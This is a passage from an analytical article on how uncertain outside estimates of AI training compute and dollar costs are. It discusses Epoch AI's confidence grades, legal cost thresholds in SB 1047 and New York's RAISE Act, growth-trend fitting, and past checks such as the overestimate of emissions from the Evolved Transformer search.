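Each error is half the width of the input's 90% interval, in orders of magnitude. The study's factors of 3 for chip-hours and 2 for GPU prices are 0.48 and 0.30 orders of magnitude. These combine to √(0.48² + 0.30²) = 0.56, a factor of 3.7. The published range of 0.3 to 4 times is also a factor of 3.7 either side of its geometric midpoint, so these two inputs account for nearly all of the uncertainty. For TPUs, factors of 3 and 4 combine to 5.9, slightly more than the published factor of 5.

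The table uses the same rule to show what each of Epoch AI's grades means in dollars for a $40 million estimate, assuming the price is accurate within a factor of 2.

| Grade of the compute figure | Error in compute | Error in dollars | 90% interval for a $40 million estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3.2 times | 3.8 times | $10 million to $150 million |
| Likely | 10 times | 11 times | $3.6 million to $440 million |
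| Speculative | 31 times | 34 times | $1.2 million to $1.4 billion |

(The first row uses exactly half an order of magnitude, which is a factor of 3.2.)

The largest error dominates because the rule squares the errors before adding them. Price uncertainty makes up about a quarter of the total squared error when the compute figure is Confident, but only 4% when it is Speculative. An analyst with a Speculative figure gains almost nothing from better price data and would do better to look for evidence about the hardware or the run time.

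The rule fails if the errors are related. The general formula for two inputs is:

Total error = √(error₁² + error₂² + 2 × r × error₁ × error₂)

where r is the correlation between them. If a large compute error always comes with a large price error in the same direction (r = 1), the factors multiply, and a Confident figure is accurate only within 6.3 times in dollars. If the errors always go in opposite directions (r = −1), they partly cancel, and the factor falls to 1.6. Assuming the wrong chip has a canceling effect of this kind.

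### Why is GPT-4 Speculative?

The cost study applies the same range to all its GPU-trained models, including GPT-4, and this range closely matches the dollar error for a Confident compute figure. But Epoch AI's documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate, which would make the dollar error about nine times as large.

Neither document refers to the other's ranges, but several details help explain the mismatch. The simulation assumes chip-hours are accurate within a factor of 3 for every model. That is reasonable for a typical model in the study, since many of the developers published their hardware and run times. It is less reasonable for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI didn't publish this information.

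The rule about the most uncertain value may also have lowered GPT-4's grade, although the documentation justifies the grade by the compute estimate, which it says relies on secondhand reporting. In *Compute-intensive models*, a table of Epoch AI's records, the 90% interval for GPT-4's compute runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. This is a factor of 2.3 to either side of the midpoint, which is narrower than a Confident grade allows. The record has no parameter count, and its dataset size of 4.9 trillion words has a note that begins "Speculative" and mentions SemiAnalysis, so uncertainty about the dataset size could explain the grade.

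The grades may also be older than the intervals. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* defined the grades only in words. Confident meant that no significant assumptions were necessary, and Speculative meant that Epoch AI had used "multiple assumptions which could be wrong". According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI added the numerical intervals on June 19, 2024, a few weeks after Cottier and colleagues first published their study. GPT-4 fits the older definition of Speculative. If Epoch AI attached numbers to grades it had already assigned, some grades would still reflect the kind of evidence rather than the size of the error. This is a guess, but it would also explain the MedBERT case.

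The wide interval can't be right for GPT-4 if taken literally. Its upper end is 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have taken 25,000 A100s more than six years at 40% utilization. That would have cost $1.4 billion, more than three times what OpenAI expected to spend on all its computing and data in 2022. The narrow interval is more realistic, but it holds only if the leaked details are roughly right. If the leaked chip count were badly wrong, the true figure could easily fall outside it.

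To allow for both possibilities, an analyst who gives the leak an 80% chance of being roughly right could weight the narrow range at 80% and the wide one at 20%.

Other records have similar problems. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP to train, based on Anthropic's remark that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The ends of that range are a factor of 3 from its midpoint, but Epoch AI grades the record only Likely. It grades Grok-2's record Confident, though it estimated that model's compute from xAI's statements comparing it with Grok-3 and GPT-4, and GPT-4's own record is Speculative.

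Epoch AI also uses a second set of labels in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, without giving numerical ranges for them. The two sets don't always agree:

| Model | Grade in the records | Label in the list | Basis of the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Speculative | Low-precision | Secondhand reports of hardware and run time |
| Doubao-pro | Speculative | High-precision | Unconfirmed parameter count and a guess at the tokens |
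| GLM-4 (0116) | Likely | High-precision | Reported tokens and a guessed parameter count |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Likely | Low-precision | Anthropic's remark about cost |
| GPT-4o | Speculative | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Unknown | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |

ByteDance's Doubao-pro is the worst case. Epoch AI multiplied 500 billion parameters by 8.35 trillion tokens, and its notes mark both numbers as speculative. The list seems to call the result high-precision because it came from the standard formula, but a good formula doesn't make up for poor inputs. (Epoch AI may have updated the list and the records at different times, which could explain some of the differences.)

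The notes beside each value are therefore more useful than its confidence grade, and explicit ranges like those Epoch AI gave for GPT-4.5 are better still.

### Legal cost thresholds

The width of the interval matters most when a law sets a cost threshold. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, based on average cloud prices.

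Suppose the median estimate for a model is $40 million, as for GPT-4. The $100 million threshold is 2.5 times higher, or 0.40 orders of magnitude. The error for a Confident figure is 3.8 times, or 0.58 orders of magnitude, at the ends of a 90% interval. Dividing this by 1.645 gives a standard deviation of 0.35 orders of magnitude, so the threshold is 1.12 standard deviations above the median. The chance that the true cost exceeds it is 13%.

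| Range used for the $40 million estimate | Error in dollars | Chance of exceeding $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own compute interval, with the price uncertainty | 3.0 times | 8% |
| Confident | 3.8 times | 13% |
| Likely | 11 times | 27% |
| Speculative | 34 times | 33% |

The chance that the cost exceeds the threshold rises slowly as the range widens, because a wider range also makes very low costs more likely. If the median is below the threshold, the chance stays below 50% however wide the range is.

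Other evidence can narrow the Speculative range. OpenAI's projected spending of $416 million on computing and data in 2022 is a reasonable ceiling for the cost of a training run that ended that August. Under the Speculative range, there is a 14% chance that the run cost more than that. Excluding those cases lowers the chance that it cost more than $100 million from 33% to 23%.

The price basis matters even more than the confidence grade. SB 1047 specified cloud prices, but the $40 million estimate is an amortized cost. Doubling it to approximate the rental price gives $80 million, which raises the chance of exceeding $100 million to 39%, even with the Confident range.

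These probabilities describe what outsiders know. A developer knows what hardware it used and for how long, and SB 1047 relied on the developer's reasonable assessment of the cost. The bill would probably not have covered GPT-4 anyway, because the model's estimated compute is a fifth of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

New York came closer to regulating by cost. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, with thresholds based on compute cost, although lawmakers had already agreed to replace them (Loring, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original version covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in aggregate. The $100 million threshold was therefore a total across models, unlike the threshold in SB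 1047.

A model with an estimated cost of $40 million has a more than 99% chance of having passed the $5 million test with the Confident range, and an 83% chance with the Speculative one. Totals are easier to estimate than single runs because independent errors partly offset each other. If a developer had trained three models at an estimated $40 million each, all with Confident compute figures, the total would be accurate to within a factor of about 2.4, compared with 3.8 for a single model.

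The amended RAISE Act instead defines large frontier developers by revenue, as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that New York borrowed its developer categories from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in 2025. The California text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model by compute alone, as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run.

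Recent federal proposals also set thresholds for companies rather than individual training runs. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Another House bill uses a company's total spending on AI development, which PolicyRisk says must be at least $1 billion over 36 months, with a higher tier at $10 billion. Outsiders can check company totals like these against audited accounts much more easily than the cost of one run.

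These laws still use compute thresholds, so the grades matter to outsiders who want to know which models qualify. Epoch AI lists 33 models as over the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It believed another 22 were below the threshold but couldn't confidently rule them out, in some cases because their confidence intervals extended past it.

More models also exceed any fixed threshold each year. Epoch AI concludes that regulators using compute thresholds would have to cope with a large number of models or raise the thresholds over time. Cost thresholds have the same problem, since the cost of the most expensive model rises from $40 million to $100 million in a little over a year at the growth rate Cottier and colleagues found.

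### Why a trend can be better known than its points

That growth rate is 2.4-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The interval is surprisingly narrow, since any single cost estimate behind it could be wrong by a factor of three or four.

The study fitted a line to the logarithm of cost for 41 models from about eight years. Growing 2.4-fold a year for eight years multiplies costs about 1,100 times, so an error of a factor of four at any one point barely tilts the line. Independent errors also tend to cancel, because some estimates are too high and others too low. The resulting uncertainty in the yearly growth is roughly:

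Error in growth = error per model ÷ (√number of models × spread of dates)

The spread is the standard deviation of the release dates, about 2.4 years if the models are evenly spaced. An error of 3.8 times is 0.58 orders of magnitude, so the error in growth is 0.58 ÷ (6.4 × 2.4) = 0.038 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 1.09. This puts the growth rate between 2.2 and 2.6 times a year. Even if every figure had the Speculative error of 34 times, the growth rate would be between about 1.9 and 3.0 times a year.

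The published interval is calculated from the scatter of costs around the line, so it already includes independent errors. The scatter also puts a rough limit on the size of those errors. The line explains 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 orders of magnitude around it. The costs can't all have Speculative errors, because those errors alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.93, before counting any real differences between models.

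An error that all the estimates share doesn't cancel out, but it doesn't affect the growth rate if it stays constant. Rental-price costs are about twice amortized costs, yet they grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. Assuming slower depreciation lowered the costs by 15% on average and assuming faster depreciation raised them by 10%, but neither changed the growth rate significantly.

A shared error that changes over time affects the trend. If the 2016 cost estimates were right and the error grew steadily until the 2023 estimates were half the true costs, the true growth rate would be about 2.6. If the 2023 estimates were a tenth of the true costs, the rate would be 3.2, well outside the published interval.

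Cottier and colleagues calculated every TPU's cost in the same way and got about $5,000 for each generation, so a mistake in the method would affect the cost estimates for all of Google's models. Without models trained on TPUs, the growth rate is 3.0, with an interval of 2.4 to 3.7. The difference could be because the TPU costs are wrong, or because Google's spending grew more slowly than other companies'.

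The definition of training compute may introduce another error that changes over time. Epoch AI asks whether a model's total should include the compute a larger model used to generate synthetic training data for it. If developers increasingly train on such data, an analyst who leaves that compute out will understate the totals for recent models more than those for older ones.

The interval also doesn't cover the choice of which models to include. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) used 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 and found that costs grew about 3.2-fold a year, which is above the later study's interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The earlier study covered a different period and a broader set of systems, so both results may be right for their own data. But 2.0 to 2.9 is too narrow a range for the growth of AI training costs in general.

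Missing models are a growing problem because developers now disclose the least about their largest models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, and says these figures probably understate the real growth because several leading developers stopped publishing theirs.

The same thing may be happening to costs. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the cost of the most expensive training run so far, using Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, and finds that it has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have raised it about 18-fold. Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million for Grok 4, released in mid-2025, is 12 times its figure for GPT-4 before adjusting for inflation, so Grok 4 probably accounts for the whole increase. Epoch AI also describes it as the largest known training run. The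 chart can't show whether the record has stood for a year because no developer spent more or because nobody has estimated what the closed 2026 models cost.

A forecast depends on the trend's level as well as its growth rate. Cottier and colleagues started from GPT-4's estimated cost of $40 million and projected that the most expensive announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The interval for the growth rate alone gives a range of $560 million to $2.3 billion. If the $40 million is too low by a factor of 3.8, the trend would have reached $1 billion a year and a half earlier. They acknowledge that a bias in the level of their estimates could make that date earlier.

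### Do reprints keep the grades?

Epoch AI marks Speculative models with a question mark on its charts. Others tend to leave out the marks and grades when they republish the data.

Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2025) gives costs for 48 models without grades or ranges. According to the notes, the costs allow for depreciation and cover only the final training run, though a shorter description calls them "the cost of developing the AI system". The series includes all seven models on Epoch AI's list whose compute it imputed from benchmark scores, alongside Llama 3.1-405B, whose compute Meta reported, and Mistral Large, whose compute Epoch AI calculated from a known training cost. Estimating Mistral Large's cost from that compute would only reverse the calculation, possibly with a different hourly rate.

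Stanford HAI's 2026 report also leaves confidence grades out of its compute charts, which distinguish sectors and countries. GPT-4, Doubao-pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore appear as ordinary points beside DeepSeek-V3. Readers can't tell which points are weak, although a footnote explains that Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores, and the text warns that recent US-China comparisons are uncertain because American developers don't report their compute.

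News stories shorten the figures further. Tom's Hardware (2025), reporting on the previous year's AI Index, wrote that Grok-2 cost an estimated $107 million to train. Given the Confident range, the chance that it cost more than $100 million is only 53%, although the reported figure appears to put it above that threshold.

Rankings are uncertain for the same reason. *AI's Never Just One Thing*, a training-cost report hosted on Hugging Face, uses different marker shapes on its chart to show confidence, but its text repeats Epoch AI's estimates of $218 million for Grok 3 and $334 million for GPT-4.5 without ranges. If both models had compute figures graded Confident and the errors were independent, the chance that GPT-4.5 cost more would be about 64%.

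An estimate can also be reported with more digits than the evidence supports. Stanford HAI puts the emissions from training Grok 4 at 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. Emissions depend on how many chips ran and for how long, and Epoch AI considers its own estimate of Grok 4's chip-hours quite uncertain.

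## How have outside estimates fared when better figures came out?

Few models have both an outside estimate and a later, better figure, so few confidence grades can be tested. Cottier and colleagues looked for developers that had reported their compute use and its cost, and found only two usable models, BLOOM-176B and OPT-175B.

### Two checks on the price

BLOOM's final run took 1,161,261 A100 chip-hours. Cottier and colleagues had no bill for the run, so they estimated its cost from the project's records. The grant was €3 million, and the run used 37.24% of the project's energy. If cost is proportional to energy, the run cost about $1.2 million. For OPT-175B, Meta's training logbook gives 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour for the whole cluster, or $1.98 million.

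| Model | Cost implied by records | Rental-price estimate | Amortized estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | $1.2 million | $2.0 million (1.7 times too high) | $0.8 million to $0.9 million (1.3 to 1.5 times too low) |
| OPT-175B | $1.98 million | $1.5 million (1.3 times too low) | $0.7 million (2.8 times too low) |

(The study gives both $0.8 million and $0.9 million for BLOOM's amortized cost.)

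The figures from the records are rough too. BLOOM's page on Hugging Face puts the whole project at the equivalent of $2 million to $5 million in cloud computing. The final run's share would be $0.7 million to $1.9 million, a range that includes the amortized estimate and falls just short of the rental-price one. OPT's hourly rate of $2,500 was approximate. At $2,000 an hour, the run would have cost $1.59 million, within 6% of the rental-price estimate. If the $2,500 was a rental rate, it isn't a fair test of the amortized estimate, which should be lower.

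Cottier and colleagues knew how many chip-hours both models had used, so these checks test only the prices, not how well anyone can infer the chip-hours of a secret run. Every estimate in the table except OPT's amortized one is within the factor of two that the study allows for GPU prices.

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), a study mostly by Google researchers, compared two online emissions calculators with its own figures, which were based largely on measurements. One calculator's estimates were 0.53 to 1.64 times the study's figures, and the other's were 0.91 to 2.42 times. As with prices, the last step of the calculation was usually right to within about a factor of two.

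### GPT-3's hidden utilization

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's training compute as 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI later told Patterson and colleagues that its V100 chips had each run at 24.6 trillion operations per second, 20% of their peak speed. At that rate, the training run took about 3.5 million chip-hours.

An analyst who assumed 40% utilization would have estimated 1.7 million chip-hours and, at any given hourly price, would have arrived at half the true cost. Assuming 30%, the bottom of the usual range, would still have given only 2.3 million chip-hours.

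The default run time would have caused an error in the other direction. Patterson and colleagues took their figure of 10,000 chips from an Nvidia press release, a count that implies a run of 14.8 days. Using the default of 33 days instead gives 7.9 million chip-hours, more than twice the true number. Either mistake would still have kept the estimate within the factor of three that Epoch AI's Confident grade allows.

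### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a harder test, because outsiders had to infer its compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. In January 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the model cost "a few $10M's to train" and declined to give an exact number. Epoch AI's estimate probably doesn't depend on his remark, because Epoch AI first imputed the model's compute for an analysis that used a database snapshot from January 7, about three weeks before the essay.

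Comparing the two requires a price. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour:

3.6 × 10^25 ÷ (989 trillion × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 25 million chip-hours

25 million × $2 ≈ $50 million

This agrees with "a few $10M's". Amodei was also clearer than usual about what his figure covers. A footnote in the essay distinguishes the cost of training a specific model from the much higher cost of research and development.

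The essay also implies a tighter limit, though Amodei doesn't state it. He argued that the normal fall in costs would have made DeepSeek-V3 cost about an eighth as much to train as US models from a year earlier, and that V3 was "on-trend at best". If V3 cost $6 million, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost at most about $48 million, and probably less. The $50 million estimate would then be slightly too high, which is the expected direction of error because most known biases in benchmark imputation push estimates up.

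But almost any reasonable guess would have been consistent with Amodei's remark. If "a few" can mean anything from two to nine, the remark covers $20 million to $90 million. At the same prices, the seven imputed figures on Epoch AI's list correspond to costs from $22 million to $90 million, so all seven fall within that range, including the figure for GPT-4.5, which looks much too low. An analyst who ignored the benchmark scores and assumed that Anthropic used as much compute as Meta did for Llama 3.1-405B would have estimated $53 million, also in that range.

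The conversion to dollars adds more uncertainty. With utilization of 30 to 50% and prices of $1.50 to $3, Amodei's remark is consistent with anything from 7 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Even that range assumes that Anthropic used H100s and 16-bit arithmetic.

A rough calculation suggests that the agreement is only weak evidence that Epoch AI's method is as accurate for closed models as for open ones. When Epoch AI tested the method on open models, errors rarely exceeded a factor of five. If it is just as accurate for closed models, the true cost behind a $50 million estimate had about a 63% chance of being between $20 million and $90 million. If imputed figures are accurate only to within a factor of 31, the limit Epoch AI sets for its Speculative grade, the chance was 28%. The agreement therefore favors the higher accuracy by only a little over two to one, before allowing for errors in the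 price.

Amodei also had a reason to give a low number. He was arguing that DeepSeek's costs were not extraordinary, and a low cost for Claude 3.5 Sonnet supported that argument. The remark may still be true, but nobody outside Anthropic can check it.

A month later, Anthropic corrected the writer Ethan Mollick about its next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to a note Mollick added to an article, quoted in Willison (2025), the company contacted him and said that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At the prices used above, 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million, so anyone who had put the model in that class, as Mollick apparently had, was too high by a factor of 1.6 to 7.

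Epoch AI's compute range for the model relies on this remark, so an analyst can't use the remark to check the range. An independent test would need an estimate made before the disclosure, and those are easy to lose when a database replaces its old values.

### An estimate that was 88 times too high

The best-documented large error in this field is in an estimate of emissions rather than dollars, but that estimate started from chip-hours, as a cost estimate does. In 2019, Google researchers published the Evolved Transformer, an improved version of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They found it by neural architecture search, in which a computer trains thousands of candidate designs and keeps the best. They did not report the energy used or the emissions.

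Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated the emissions from that search. They multiplied the number of chips by the number of training steps, the hours per step and the emissions per chip-hour:

8 × 979 million × 0.00028 × 0.2855 pounds ≈ 626,000 pounds

An outside estimate put the emissions from Google's neural architecture search at 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, about five times what a car emits in its lifetime, including fuel. Two years later, Patterson and colleagues, who included everyone who had run the search, put the real figure at 3.2 tons. The outside estimate was 88 times too high for the search Google had run.

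| Assumption in the 2019 estimate | What Google did | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Eight chips for each candidate, with large batches | One chip, with batches an eighth of the size | 8 times too high |
| Full-size candidate models | Smaller models that trained faster | 2.3 times too high |
| Nvidia P100 chips | Google's TPU v2 chips, which did more work per watt | 3.3 times too high |
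| A data center with 58% energy overhead, the US average | 10% overhead | 1.4 times too high |
| Average US electricity, 0.423 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour | Electricity in Georgia, 0.431 kg | Almost none |

The first two rows have the same cause and together account for a factor of 18.7. Google had tested the candidates on a version of the task that needed less compute, called a proxy task, and scaled up only the best designs. Strubell and colleagues assumed that every candidate had trained at full size, so they counted 2.2 million P100 chip-hours when the proxy task would have needed fewer than 120,000.

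Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that the details were in Google's paper but scattered over several subsections, where an outsider could easily miss them. An analyst pricing the search would have made the same mistake in the dollar estimate. An error of 18.7 times is too large for Epoch AI's Likely grade but within the Speculative one.

The factors in the other rows multiply to nearly five, and whether they count as errors depends on what was being estimated. Strubell and colleagues modeled a hypothetical typical organization using common GPUs in an average data center, and their estimate for that case was 18.7 times too high. It was 88 times too high only as an estimate for Google.

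Emma Strubell replied to the criticism on Twitter, after several posts by Google's Jeff Dean, one of Patterson's co-authors. Strubell accepted that Google's figures were "technically more correct" but said this was mainly because Google had used proprietary information, such as the carbon intensity of its data centers. Strubell also complained that Dean kept making "sensationalized claims" about the paper's errors.

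The reply is only partly convincing. By Google's figures, the carbon intensity in Georgia was about the same as the US average, so knowing it would hardly have changed the estimate. Google also publishes the energy overhead of its data centers. The speed and power use of the TPUs were harder for an outsider to find, and they explain a factor of 3.3 in the error. But the largest part of the error came from overlooking the proxy task, which Google had disclosed.

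Patterson's group credited Strubell and colleagues with "considerable effort" in the 2021 paper and thanked Strubell for suggestions. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) called the faulty estimates "understandable given the lack of access to internal information". On the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a speaker who is evidently Strubell says Google wrote the 2022 paper almost entirely for public relations. Google did have an interest in a low number, and the corrected figure relies on its own measurements. But readers can check the proxy task without trusting those measurements, because it appears in the earlier paper.

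### Mistaking the search for a training run

Later readers made a much larger mistake. According to Patterson and colleagues, some papers treated the estimate for the search, which Google ran once, as the cost of training a single model. Their authors believed that training the Evolved Transformer took more than 2 million GPU-hours and cost millions of dollars. Training the medium-sized version actually took 120 TPU-hours, cost $40 and emitted 2.4 kilograms of CO2 equivalent.

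The five-car figure is about 120,000 times that amount. The original estimation error accounts for a factor of 88. The remaining factor of about 1,350 comes from confusing the search with a training run. At the same 33 cents per TPU-hour, even the whole search would have cost only about $11,000, far less than millions of dollars.

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-wrote, traces how the figure spread. It explains that the 2019 paper was for specialists who would understand what the estimate covered, but one of that paper's authors tweeted the table with the five-car figure, and news outlets including *Forbes* and *MIT Technology Review* picked it up. The 2019 paper had also reported training runs that emitted as little as 26 pounds.

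The claim that training a language model emits as much as five cars kept spreading after Google corrected it in 2021. Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use, which must all postdate the correction, and found that 9% repeated the claim.

The faulty five-car estimate for the search soon became too low as a figure for large language models. Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 had emitted 552 tons, almost twice that estimate. Luccioni and colleagues cite Meta's report of 11,390 tons for the Llama 3 family, about 40 times the five-car estimate. An estimate that is far too high for the work it describes can therefore still be far too low for other work that readers apply it to.

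### Which estimates get checked?

The few models whose cost estimates can be checked are not typical of the ones whose costs people argue about. BLOOM and OPT have usable records because their developers were unusually open. BLOOM's final run used about a fiftieth as many chip-hours as GPT-4's, according to leaked figures for GPT-4. Neither BLOOM nor OPT had the long reinforcement learning stage that now makes utilization hard to estimate.

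Developers also choose which outside estimates to correct. Google disputed an emissions estimate and Anthropic contacted Mollick about a compute estimate, both of which were too high. Companies have less reason to correct underestimates of either, so overestimates are probably more common among known errors than among all errors.

Two or three successful checks are also too few to show whether a 90% interval contains the true cost 90% of the time. The true costs of BLOOM and OPT both appear to fall within Cottier and colleagues' range of 0.3 to 4 times the amortized estimate. But a range that contained the true cost only 70% of the time would pass two checks out of two about half the time. It would take nine successes in a row to make a 70% range an unlikely explanation, because such a range would pass all nine checks only about 4% of the time.

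A single failure can be more informative, because it may reveal a mistake that analysts can look for in other estimates. The Evolved Transformer case gives anyone estimating the cost of experiments a reason to ask whether the developer ran them at full size. The answer also affects the multipliers that analysts use for development cost, since a hundred small trials may cost less than one large one.

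The most useful disclosure for testing current methods would be the chip-hours and hourly price of GPT-4's final training run, which analysts have already estimated in several ways. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on chips that are now several generations old.
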